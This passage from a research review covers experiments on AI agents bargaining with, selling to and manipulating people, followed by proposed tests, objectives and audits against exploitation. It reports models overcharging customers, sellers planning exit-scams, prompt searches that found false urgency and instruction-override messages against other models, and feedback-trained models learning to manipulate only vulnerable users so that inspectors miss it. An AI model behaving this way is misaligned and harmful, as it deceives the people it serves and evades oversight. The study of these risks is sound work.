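The aware player wins because it acts as a leader, committing first and knowing that the other player will best-respond. In Chicken, it drives on every time. The learner finds that it loses 10 by driving on and 1 by swerving, so it swerves. When two aware players meet, each waits for the other to adapt and neither ever does. They earn nothing in battle of the sexes and −10 a round in Chicken.

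The two ties also explain why two aware players choose heads about half the time in matching pennies. Waldner and colleagues describe this as finding the equilibrium, but under their procedure an aware player sees two actions of equal value and picks one at random. It does the same in Ochs's game, where an even split is not the column player's equilibrium strategy.

Outside a simulation, the company's agent is more likely to be the leader than the person is. A company can give an agent a fixed policy and use it with thousands of customers, who then learn that the policy won't change. The aware player's results reasonably illustrate the advantage of being the leader, but an agent would also have this advantage over unbiased customers.

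### What the simulation can support

The learning player is the only one whose bias could have affected the results, but it also differs from the AI agent in keeping a larger table of scores, forming explicit beliefs about its opponent and treating its reference point as part of its situation. To isolate the bias, the simulation would need a player that had all these features but maximised its average payoff. Without one, we cannot tell whether the learning player gave way in battle of the sexes because of prospect theory or because its scores adjusted differently.

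Some of its reference points also have little to do with human psychology. In the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs run from −3 to 0, reference points based on the expected payoff went above 20 and below −30, which few people would consider normal results. This happened because the program calculated them from its internal scores, which can drift far from the payoffs.

No people took part in the study, and Waldner and colleagues say they did not set out to predict how people behave. They conclude that the effect of prospect-theory preferences on competitive results is unclear. This is a fair reading of their data, since these preferences were a consistent disadvantage in one game but not in several others.

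### People against an algorithm trained for profit

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, recruited 1,847 people online to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Players earned 90 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the other player earned nothing. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability of 40, 55 or 85 per cent. Each person played ten games.

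One group played against other people. Another faced an imitator, an algorithm that picked someone from the first group at random and copied what that person had done in similar situations. A third faced an optimiser, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible against the imitator. The optimiser based each choice on what both players had done in the first round and in the latest one. Everyone knew which kind of opponent they had.

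Whether cooperation is worth the risk depends on how long the game is likely to last. Suppose a player thinks there is an even chance that the opponent will always defect, and an even chance that the opponent will cooperate until somebody defects. Let δ be the probability of another round. After cancelling what the two sides have in common, opening with cooperation and continuing only if the other cooperates beats constant defection when

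$$\frac{90}{1-\delta} \ge 120 + \frac{40}{1-\delta}$$

which gives a δ of at least 7/12, or about 58 per cent. The optimiser had no access to this theory, and it had trained on the behaviour of people who often cooperated when the theory advises against it. It still opened with defection every time at 40 and 55 per cent, and with cooperation every time at 85 per cent. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, similarly find that what makes people cooperate more in this game largely does the same for learning algorithms, although the algorithms tend to use different strategies.

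These were the average payoffs:

| Chance of another round | Person facing a person | Person facing the imitator | Imitator | Person facing the optimiser | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57.20 | 59.89 | 46.18 | 37.09 | 47.19 |
| 55% | 61.37 | 64.52 | 47.07 | 37.40 | 45.20 |
| 85% | 69.57 | 66.31 | 63.39 | 87.37 | 56.12 |

In the two shorter games, a player who follows the theory defects, and two such players earn 40 points each per round. People playing one another cooperated in the first round of 41 per cent of games at the lowest probability and 53 per cent at the middle one. Their trust was a mistake by the theory's standard, but it earned them averages of about 57 and 61 points a round, 17 and 21 more than if they had both followed the theory.

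Against the optimiser, the same people would have been better off defecting throughout. They opened with cooperation in about 10 per cent of the shorter games and earned about 3 points less than the 40 they could have guaranteed. The optimiser earned 5 to 7 points more than 40, because each time a person cooperates while it defects, the person loses 40 points and the optimiser gains 80. This exploitation was modest, and people quickly learned to avoid it. More than half opened with cooperation in their first game, but the share dropped sharply in the second and was close to zero by the tenth. The averages leave out the first three games, so they understate how much a newcomer loses against the optimiser.

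People lost far more when their earnings are compared with what they earned from one another, about 20 points at the lowest probability and 24 at the middle one. This loss arose because the person and the algorithm failed to cooperate, and hardly any of it went to the optimiser. At 55 per cent the optimiser earned 45.20, less than the 47.07 that the imitator earned in the same position without maximising anything.

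In the longest games, people beat the optimiser by 31 points. The optimiser always opened with cooperation, while 43 per cent of the people it faced opened with defection. It earned 7 points less than the imitator, although its training had rewarded it only for profit. The imitator it trained against had copied people who believed they were playing other people and who opened with cooperation 77 per cent of the time. When people knew they were facing a profit-maximising algorithm, they were less cooperative than the imitator had been in training.

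They also cooperated less with the imitator than with one another, even though it behaved much as people do. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports a similar reaction in paid games where ChatGPT made one player's decisions. But in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found that cooperation in mixed groups depended on how members behaved, not on whether they were human. People may find it easier to treat a machine differently when it is their only opponent.

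Blonski and colleagues studied readiness to trust, which raises a person's payoff when playing with other people, slightly lowers it against an agent that always defects, and matters less than how long the relationship is likely to last. They did not measure loss aversion, and they had not planned the payoff comparison in advance.

### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a March 2026 experiment with a much more capable opponent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At the University of Osaka, 78 people bargained over 100 points, either against one another or against GPT-5.4. The first player proposes a split, which the second player can accept or answer with a counteroffer. The first player can then accept the counteroffer or make a final offer. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing.

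Delay is expensive. With each new stage, the first player's points shrink to 60 per cent of their value and the second player's to 40 per cent. If both players cared only about points, they could reason backwards:

1. At the last stage the first player would take everything, which is worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 after two delays.
2. At the second stage the second player would therefore have to offer 60, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. That leaves 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
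3. At the first stage the first player would therefore offer 16 and keep 84.

Almost nobody made an offer close to that one. Each person played ten rounds in one of three versions, with a random role each round. In the third version, GPT-5.4's earnings could be paid to another participant.

| | Facing a person | Facing GPT-5.4 | Facing GPT-5.4 that may earn for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
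| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Person's payoff as first player | 51.36 | 56.28 | 55.66 |
| Person's payoff as second player | 38.02 | 36.70 | 40.23 |

Averaged over the two roles, people earned 46.5 against GPT-5.4 and 44.7 against one another. They offered the model less than they offered each other, and it usually accepted. Both sides also got nothing less often, in 5 of the 260 bargains in the ordinary version with GPT-5.4, compared with 11 of the 130 between people.

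As second players, people did slightly worse against the model. It offered 40 in 128 of its 130 openings, and people turned down 18 of its offers. Each time, they made a counteroffer that would have left them with less than the original offer even if the model had accepted it. If people had accepted every offer of 40, they would have averaged 40 instead of 36.70.

Being ready to refuse low offers helps a person only if the proposer knows about it, and GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier rounds. The person therefore lost the payoff from the offers they refused without getting better offers in return. An agent that learned from refusals might have offered more.

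The model might also have offered less. Over the ten rounds, people's acceptance of its low offers rose to nearly 100 per cent, and in the second half they accepted such offers more often from the model than from people. They also reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with the model. Someone who has come to accept 40 may also accept 35, but we can't tell from this experiment because the model hardly ever offered so little.

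GPT-5.4 did not behave like an expected-utility player. In the ordinary version, it rejected 20 of the 130 opening offers it received, then made counteroffers that left it an average of 42 points, worth 16.8 after the delay. It would have earned more in all 20 cases by accepting the original offer. This behaviour fits poorly with the proposal in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) that language models reproduce the textbook solution of well-known games while people deviate from it. The textbook offer here is 16, but the model nearly always offered 40.

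Fu and colleagues gave the model the rules, its role and the history of the current round, and left its reasoning settings at their defaults. The results therefore show how people fare against a general-purpose model, but provide little evidence of how they would fare against an agent trained to win at bargaining.

The third version is closer to real commerce, where somebody receives an agent's earnings. People were much more willing to accept low offers from GPT-5.4 when another participant might receive its earnings. Participants had to infer this, because they were told only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings. Some may therefore have accepted for other reasons. If concern for the other participant explains the change, a company could encourage that concern by reminding customers that its agent works for a small business or a named seller.

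### Separate groups, and people who carry the risk

A larger bargaining study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested people and AI agents in separate groups, so no person bargained against a machine. In the human groups, 216 people traded coloured chips in threes. Each player had private values for most of the colours and kept the gains from trade. Groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of purpose-built Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agents updated their estimates of one another's values after every offer.

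In the games with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible total gain, the better language model 62 per cent, and the Bayesian agents between 74 and 80 per cent across versions. Each group traded only among its own members, so these figures don't measure who would profit in a mixed group. The Bayesian agents proposed aggressive trades because they assumed that other players would accept any trade that left them better off, but people who care about fairness might well refuse. Both language models date from May 2024, nearly two years before GPT-5.4 bargained in Osaka.

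Experiments that do pit people against machines, several of which Fu and colleagues review, have found other kinds of costs. Erlei and co-authors found that many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when the choice cost them money. In scenarios about haggling, Shen and Jin found that people adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm made the offer, because they assumed it was better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. A seller could benefit from this deference without knowing prospect theory.

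The result most relevant to loss aversion comes from Chen and Huang (2026), also in that review. People played retailers and negotiated a wholesale price and quantity with a language model supplier. In most versions, the results resembled those between two people. But the model obtained higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the profit when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

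Loss-averse retailers might concede more when unsold stock threatens them with a loss. But carrying that risk could also weaken an unbiased retailer's bargaining position. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure each retailer's loss aversion beforehand and check whether the more loss-averse retailers conceded more.

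## Do agents trained for profit learn to exploit people?

GPT-5.4 offered people 40 points in nearly every bargain in Osaka, but nobody had trained it to earn as much as possible. A company could train its sales agent to do that. People who worry about such agents make three claims: that an agent can manipulate people when its operator tells it to, that an agent rewarded for profit learns to exploit people without being told to, and that agents already in use exploit people at scale. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a model that manipulates people on request may never do so unasked.

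### Agents with orders to manipulate

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for the first claim from a randomised experiment. In it, 233 people each discussed three everyday decisions with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Some people chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Every decision had one good option and three bad ones, such as a cheap product whose subscription would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. People rated the options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

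One version of the assistant tried to help. Another had a hidden target, one of the bad options. Its prompt promised 100 points for steering the person there, 50 for either of the other bad options and nothing for the good one. A third version had the same target and also a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. The table shows how often people moved to a bad option:

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
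|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden target | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden target and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for the first two purchase figures, which is still a wide gap.) The list of tactics did not make the assistant more effective, so an operator apparently doesn't need to know any psychology. The list did make people more likely to notice a hidden motive. In the purchase decisions, 29 per cent mentioned signs of one when the assistant had the list, compared with 13 per cent when it had only the target. Most people still found both manipulative versions helpful.

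The products were imaginary and nobody spent money, so people had little reason to resist. The experiment still supports the first claim well, but it provides no evidence for the second, because the points were only words in a prompt and the model never learned from them. Sabour and colleagues suggest that agents not designed to manipulate could have similar effects, but both of their manipulative assistants had explicit instructions to move people towards harmful options.

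### Agents with orders to make money

A milder instruction is to earn as much as possible, with no method specified. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this instruction in a market for expert services, where customers cannot judge what they need, as with car repairs or medical treatment.

Each customer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. The expert can provide an expensive treatment, which costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, or a cheap one, which costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. In the version without rules, an expert can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

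Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the experts, with real people as customers. Its prompt gave it one objective, to maximise its own payoff in a one-off encounter, and stated that a real person would receive its earnings and that its choices would affect real customers' payoffs. Without rules, the model always provided the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Only 15 to 20 per cent of human experts overcharged, and about 70 per cent were honest with all four of their customers.

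These are the total earnings of four customers and four experts in the market without rules:

| Experts | Customers who used an expert | Customers' earnings | Experts' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Claude, with the rules of the game only | 44% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Claude, with records of markets between AI agents | 50% | −0.8 | 10.0 |
| Claude, with records of markets between people | 47% | −0.3 | 9.3 |

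Four customers who stayed at home would have earned 6.4, so people lost money by trusting Claude, although they gained when they trusted one another. In the second row, Claude charged 5 for a treatment that worked half the time, so a customer earned 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0 on average. Claude profited from misplaced trust rather than from loss aversion or misweighted probabilities.

Profit does not explain everything Claude did. In another version of the game, experts had to charge for the treatment they provided. With records of human markets, Claude set prices of 4 and 8, which gave it a profit of 2 on either treatment. It still provided only the cheaper one, so customers with a big problem paid for a treatment that did not work.

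Erlei also removed the instruction to maximise payoff, and Claude still tended to cheat. This is limited evidence that exploitation appears unprompted, because other copies of Claude played the customers in this version. The prompt also still contained an instruction to find a strategy, and reminders that the model would never meet the customer again and had no legal duty to solve the problem. In a later simulation by Erlei and Lukas Meub, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models with no stated objective also cheated. In both studies, instructions to care about fairness or about the two sides' total payoff removed most of the cheating in markets without rules. The cheating with no stated objective may therefore depend heavily on the rest of the prompt.

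### Sellers with a reputation to lose

A seller who meets a customer only once has little reason to be honest, and customer ratings are supposed to change that. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) tested language models as sellers in an online marketplace with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. The models advertised deceptively to human buyers when ratings were the only check on them.

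In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how such sellers treat their reputations. Both sellers and buyers were GPT-4o agents. The sellers pursued profit over several rounds and remembered earlier results. An honest sale earned a seller 4 for a high-quality product and 1 for a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller 6 and cost the buyer 4. Buyers' ratings became public only after a delay.

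The researchers asked the sellers what they planned to do before the sellers acted. Every seller planned to cheat shortly before leaving the market, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. About 63 per cent planned to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity, and 43 per cent planned to take advantage of the opening rounds, before any ratings appeared. Human sellers do some of this too. Lei and colleagues cite an eBay study in which negative feedback rose 44 per cent before sellers left.

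The sellers cheated less than their plans suggested. About 46 of 357 sales, or 13 per cent, involved a false claim about quality. The number of low-quality products fell from 48 in the first round to between 10 and 13 in later rounds, too few for a large burst of cheating at the end. Asking a model whether it would use a loophole may also prompt it to include one in its plan.

Profit influenced the sellers' behaviour. When they could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose if the claim proved false, deceptive sales fell to 14 out of 462. Messages about rising fees, a price war or debt did not raise cheating above its original level. With ratings alone, the runs with these messages had between 7 and 10 deceptive sales, but the sellers in them could also talk to one another, which may explain the result.

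Each condition had only five runs, and the researchers chose payoffs that made deception the most profitable choice in any single sale. Sellers could not change their prices, so they could not earn more by offering a better deal. The simulation therefore shows that agents will take an opportunity to cheat, but not how often they would have one in a real market.

### Letting profit choose the tactics

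In the experiments so far, a model read its goal in a prompt and acted on it. The second claim is about a stronger process, in which an agent tries many approaches and keeps the profitable ones. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, built such a process around GPT-5.2. The model started with a description of the game and an instruction to maximise its own payoff. A program then wrote variants of this prompt, played each one against a fixed opponent (one of six language models), kept the variants that earned most and repeated this up to five times. Nothing in the search rewarded or penalised deception.

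In one game, two players divide 100 and each has a cost of 30. A deal therefore leaves 40 to share, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. These are the average profits against four of the six opponents:

| Opponent | GPT-5.2 before the search | GPT-5.2 after the search | Opponent after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
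| Another GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the two sides split the gains about equally. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-120B was accepting 5 out of 100 despite its cost of 30, when it could have refused and lost nothing. The two profits in the last row add up to 26 rather than 40, which implies that the opponent refused about a third of the time. When it agreed, it lost about 20 on average.

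The search found the same kind of advantage in the other three games. One was about paying for a shared project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each player. GPT-5.2 learned to get GPT-OSS-120B to pay the whole cost, which left GPT-OSS-120B with a loss of 30.

The profitable prompts relied on false urgency, extreme opening offers, invented limits and misleading accounts of the rules, though some just proposed an even split. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the agent did not mainly use technical attacks, and they propose testing agents against such opponents before release. But their catalogue also includes messages that imitate official notices or override the opponent's instructions. These work because a language model can mistake a message from its opponent for an order from its operator. A human buyer would not make quite the same mistake, but false urgency and extreme opening offers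 might well work on people.

A search for profit can therefore select deception without anyone asking for it. GPT-5.2 had already learned these tactics from its training text, and the search only had to identify the profitable ones. But the opponents were models, so the study does not show that the same search would find profitable ways to deceive people.

### Evolving a negotiator's emotions

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, used a similar search to improve a buyer's emotional tactics. The buyer has seven possible emotions, including anger, sadness and a neutral state. A table of probabilities determines how it moves from one emotion to the next, and each new emotion becomes an instruction to the language model that writes the buyer's messages. The program starts with 20 policies, tests them in negotiations, and then combines and randomly alters the successful ones. If the buyer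 saves a share s of the available amount in n turns, its reward is proportional to

$$R = \frac{s}{1 + \ln n}$$

and it gets nothing if the negotiation fails. Honesty does not enter the formula.

The opponents were sellers based on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, haggling over second-hand goods and rentals from real online listings. In one test, the buyer's average savings rose from 11 per cent after one generation to 42 per cent after five. Evolved buyers also reached a deal almost every time. Buyers prompted to always act angry or disgusted often got better prices than buyers without emotional prompts, but more of their negotiations broke down.

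The paper reports that pressure and mild deception emerged from this process, including deadlines, claims of strong demand and false statements about a product's condition. But it attributes these tactics to the sellers, and only the buyers evolved. The sellers had fixed prompts that told them to get the highest possible price, so their behaviour is better evidence of how a language model responds to an ordinary sales instruction than of what it learns from profit.

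Buyers also used deception. In one published negotiation over a car, a buyer prompted to use emotional tactics pleaded that $2,000 was all it had left, then later agreed to pay $2,500. The study shows that rewarding savings can produce emotional sequences that win concessions from other models. However, Long and colleagues give examples of deception without reporting how its frequency changed between generations, so the study can't show that evolution made either side more deceptive.

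### Training on approval

A company may reward its agent for customers' approval instead of sales, on the theory that satisfied customers come back. In an early study of this kind of reward, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. Unlike the searches for better prompts or emotions, this training changed the models themselves. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings.

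Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Suppose that manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. Manipulating everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48, while manipulating only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.01. That gain is tiny, but training can still push a model towards it as long as something in the conversation reveals who is vulnerable.

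Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, an inspector who checks the model's conversations with 30 randomly chosen users has a 55 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it, although the reward was approval rather than profit and the users were simulated. Simulated users respond as their designers expect vulnerable people to. Real people might be less consistent, in which case the model would need more data to learn whom to target.

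### When a platform and its sellers both learn

In many online shops, the platform decides the order of the products and the sellers write the descriptions, and both want to influence the buyer. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated one platform and six sellers that learned by Q-learning. The platform's only income was a commission on the winning seller's bid for prominence. Each seller earned its sales profit minus the cost of its bids.

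The buyer was an AI shopping agent acting for a consumer. It had fixed biases, based on measurements of language models, and the most important was a preference for products near the top of the list. Being listed first added 1.30 to a product's attractiveness score, while the difference in quality and price between the best and worst products added about 0.05. Other things being equal, the agent was about 3.5 times as likely to choose the worst product when it was listed first as the best product when it was in the middle of the list.

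The consumer's benefit is the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Who learned | Consumer's average benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When the platform ranked products by quality, sellers that learned to maximise profit made consumers better off. Sellers of better products made more on each sale and could afford more persuasive descriptions, so persuasion steered the agent towards good products. When the platform learned too, it found that ranking by bids earned it more. Sellers of poor products could then buy the top places, where their descriptions were more effective. Neither the platform nor the sellers knew anything about the agent's biases, and they never communicated with each other.

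As in Ochs's game, much of the consumer's loss was not a gain for anyone else. Sellers' profits also fell, and the platform gained less than the consumer and sellers lost. The extra harm from having both sides learn at once depended on the bias, falling from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7 with an agent that judged only quality and price.

The simulation is a working example of the incentive argument, but Affonso built in the harmful options by letting the platform sell places and the sellers choose how much to manipulate. The agent also had to buy one of the six products every time, so a platform that served consumers badly never lost them. Affonso expects people to be harder to exploit because they vary more than copies of the same shopping agent do. But they can still lose money through an agent that buys for them. Even when consumers overrode half of the agent's recommendations, they were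 15 per cent worse off than in the fair market.

### How far the evidence reaches real customers

The trust game of Dezfouli and colleagues is still the most direct evidence that training for profit alone can teach an agent to exploit people. In it, an adversary rewarded only for its own earnings won people's trust and then kept their money. But once somebody had invested, the adversary could earn more in that round only by repaying less. The profit-trained optimiser of Blonski and colleagues, by contrast, cooperated at the start of the longest games. Agents trained for profit therefore seem to exploit people when doing so is profitable, but may cooperate if that earns them more.

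The second claim is well supported when models face other models, simulated users, or people in simple games. It is much less certain for an agent that talks to customers, can make money honestly, and has to discover which weaknesses are profitable to exploit.

The third claim has the least support from this evidence, since none of these experiments observed a deployed agent with its paying customers. Affonso reports that ChatGPT's shopping features are available to more than 700 million weekly users and that 250 million customers have used Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Those figures indicate how many people a harmful agent could reach, but not whether either product exploits anyone. Businesses also choose their agents' objectives. In another of Erlei's experiments, most human experts delegated their decisions to a language model when they could. Those who could also choose its objective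 mostly picked either pure self-interest or the largest total payoff for both sides.

To find out whether deployed agents exploit people, an investigator would need a company's records of offers and sales. The investigator would have to check whether customers paid more for the same thing after an agent was updated, and whether the increase fell mainly on those who accept defaults or misjudge small risks. A rise in profit alone would not show exploitation, because the updated agent may simply explain the product more clearly.

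### An experiment that would settle the second claim

Researchers could test the drift towards exploitation in a laboratory, using the phone cover. They would first measure each participant's loss aversion, weighting of small probabilities and tendency to accept defaults. They would then give participants real money and a virtual phone, and tell them the repair bill and the chance that the phone breaks.

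Two copies of the same language model would start with the same neutral instruction to sell covers. One would then train on its profits from several thousand sales, and the other would train for as long on a reward for accurate answers. Both could set the price, choose whether to put the cover in the basket and write their own messages. They would also need honest ways to earn more, such as explaining the risk clearly or offering a cheaper cover that more people want. Without these, the experiment would have the same weakness as the simulated market, where cheating was the obvious way to raise profit.

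The researchers would then randomly assign new participants to one of the two agents. The main measure would be how much more participants paid for the cover than they had been willing to pay when it was presented plainly as an optional extra, with the risk explained. If 10 per cent of people overpaid with the second agent and 15 per cent with the profit-trained one, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Another version, in which customers could return or leave, would test whether the prospect of future sales restrains the agent.

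The measurements taken beforehand would show where any extra profit came from. If the profit-trained agent made its extra profit mainly from people with strong biases, and left them worse off, it would have learned to exploit those biases. If it made about the same extra profit from everyone, it would probably have learned to bargain harder or sell better.

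## Designs and rules against exploitation

Any safeguard has to distinguish exploitation from correction and ordinary bargaining, which can look the same from outside. A shop that adds a cover to the basket relies on the same customer inertia whether the cover is cheap and useful or overpriced. A shop that charges 15 for an item that costs it 10 may simply be making a profit.

### Three tests on one sale

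Three questions could help identify exploitation. Is the person worse off than they would be with a neutral counterpart? Would they object if they learned the agent's method? Does the agent's gain depend on the person's bias?

Take the phone cover again, which costs the shop 10 on average. Suppose a neutral seller would explain the risk and offer the cover as an optional extra at 12. The buyer is loss-averse and tends to leave defaults alone. They also could not easily find 200 for a repair, so they would have good reason to pay 15 even without any bias. An AI seller might do any of the following:

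| What the agent does | Worse off than with the neutral seller? | Would the buyer object? | Does the gain depend on the bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cover in the basket at 40 | yes, by 28 | probably | yes |
| Explains the risk and offers the cover at 15 | yes, by 3 | probably not | no |
| Offers it at 40 and falsely claims that one screen in four breaks | yes, by 28 | yes | no |
| Puts it in the basket at 12, for a buyer who wants it but would forget to add it | no | probably not | yes |

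Only the cover in the basket at 40 is exploitation, because the agent gains from the buyer's bias and the buyer loses money as a result. A case must meet both tests to count as exploitation. Comparison with a neutral seller alone would also include the ordinary sale at 15. Asking only whether the gain depends on the bias would include the helpful default but not the lie, since an unbiased buyer who believed the lie would also pay 40.

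Whether the buyer would object is the easiest of the three to find out, because an investigator can ask the buyer. But the answers may not be stable, since a buyer who learns that the cover costs the shop 10 might object to paying 15 as well.

Comparing the outcome with a neutral seller's avoids having to decide whether loss aversion is a mistake. Even if taking the cover out of the basket would distress the buyer, the neutral seller would never have put it there, so the buyer would have had no distress to avoid and would have kept the 28. But it is hard to choose the neutral seller. If every shop in town put the cover in the basket at 40, a comparison with the typical competitor would show no loss.

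### Limits in the agent's objective

A designer can try to prevent exploitation by changing what the agent maximises. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this for programs that choose which posts or videos people see. Such a program usually maximises engagement. If it plans far enough ahead, it can increase engagement by changing users' tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

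Carroll and colleagues describe a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, u and x, and measure engagement by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Their alternative objective scores each item the user picks three times:

$$u_t \cdot x_t \;+\; u_0 \cdot x_t \;+\; u^{\text{random}}_t \cdot x_t$$

Here u_t stands for the user's current preferences, u₀ for the preferences they started with, and u^random for the ones they would have developed if the program had shown them items at random. A program that remakes a user's tastes does well on the first score and badly on the other two. These are the totals with simulated users:

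| What the program maximised | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| All three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The higher sum is expected, since the second program was trained to raise it. The fall in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30 per cent, is more useful because it shows roughly how much a company would give up. The researchers also chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, so the figures don't show how often real recommenders have this incentive.

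The method needs a model of how preferences change, because nobody can observe what a user would have liked under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues learned one from records of past interactions. Their model ranked the programs correctly, so a company could have used it to identify the safer one, but it made the worst one look better than it was. For one program trained for engagement against this model, the estimated sum was 7.17, while the true sum was 3.36.

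This penalty would not help the phone buyer, whose preferences are the same before and after the sale. The shop would need to penalise price instead. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for every 1 it charges above 16.50, the most a typical buyer pays when the cover is an optional extra. Selling the cover from the basket at 40 then scores 30 − 2 × 23.50 = −17, while selling it as an extra at 16.50 scores 6.50, so the agent would drop the basket trick. But it might learn to frighten buyers about broken screens, if that raised what they would pay for the optional cover and the shop updated the limit to match. To prevent this, the shop would have to measure the limit with buyers who had never talked to the agent.

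### Testing before release

A tester can check whether an agent's gain depends on a bias by building two simulated buyers, one with prospect-theory preferences and one without, and letting the agent sell to both. An agent that earns 30 from the biased buyer and nothing from the other fails. But the tester has to think of the bias first. If neither simulated buyer ever leaves a default alone out of inertia, an agent that relies on inertia will pass. (For agents that buy on people's behalf, the profit-trained opponents of Wang, Politi and colleagues offer a tougher test.)

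A better test uses real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as moving someone's investment towards a riskier fund or winning support for a policy. In one version, it was prompted to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive people or make things up. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

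The researchers counted eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. In conversations about policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's messages contained at least one of these tactics when the prompt asked for manipulation, and 8.8 per cent when it didn't. The two versions of the model did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, but both changed them more often than the cards did. In the investment task, both versions also made people more likely than the cards did to reverse their view and to stake a cash bonus on it, and the versions again did not differ significantly.

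Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, so they have good reason to count the tactics. But the count is a poor measure of an agent's influence. An agent that silently puts the cover in the basket, for example, would use none of the eight tactics. Results for India differed from those for Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on American buyers may not protect Indian ones. The model's conversations with simulated people also contained more manipulation than those with real people, so tests that use only simulations may be misleading.

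Even a good test covers only how the agent behaves at the time of testing. AIhub's *Governing the rise of interactive AI will require behavioral insights* (2026) argues that the harms of interactive AI build up gradually and that one-off evaluations before release miss them. For example, a sales agent that keeps learning could pass every test before release and later learn to exploit buyers' biases.

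### Auditing the records

An auditor could check for steering after the agent is released. The cleanest method is to have the shop show the neutral page to a small random group of customers, then compare what the two groups pay for the same thing. This can reveal losses that no customer would notice. If the agent overcharges people by 0.50 on average and customers' spending has a standard deviation of 20, the auditor needs about 25,000 customers in each group to detect the overcharge by the usual statistical standards. That is feasible for a large shop, and across a million customers the overcharge would total 500,000.

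The auditor might be able to use George and colleagues' measurements to tell whether the extra money comes mainly from people who are easy to steer, but a company could use the same measurements to choose its targets.

All of this requires access to the company's records, so outsiders can make only cruder comparisons. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a reporter who changed a web browser's location and found that customers in San Francisco paid more for the same New York hotel rooms than customers in Phoenix. This is evidence of personalised pricing but not of exploited bias, since San Franciscans may be richer. A regulator can require companies to disclose more. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and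 pay.

### An agent of one's own

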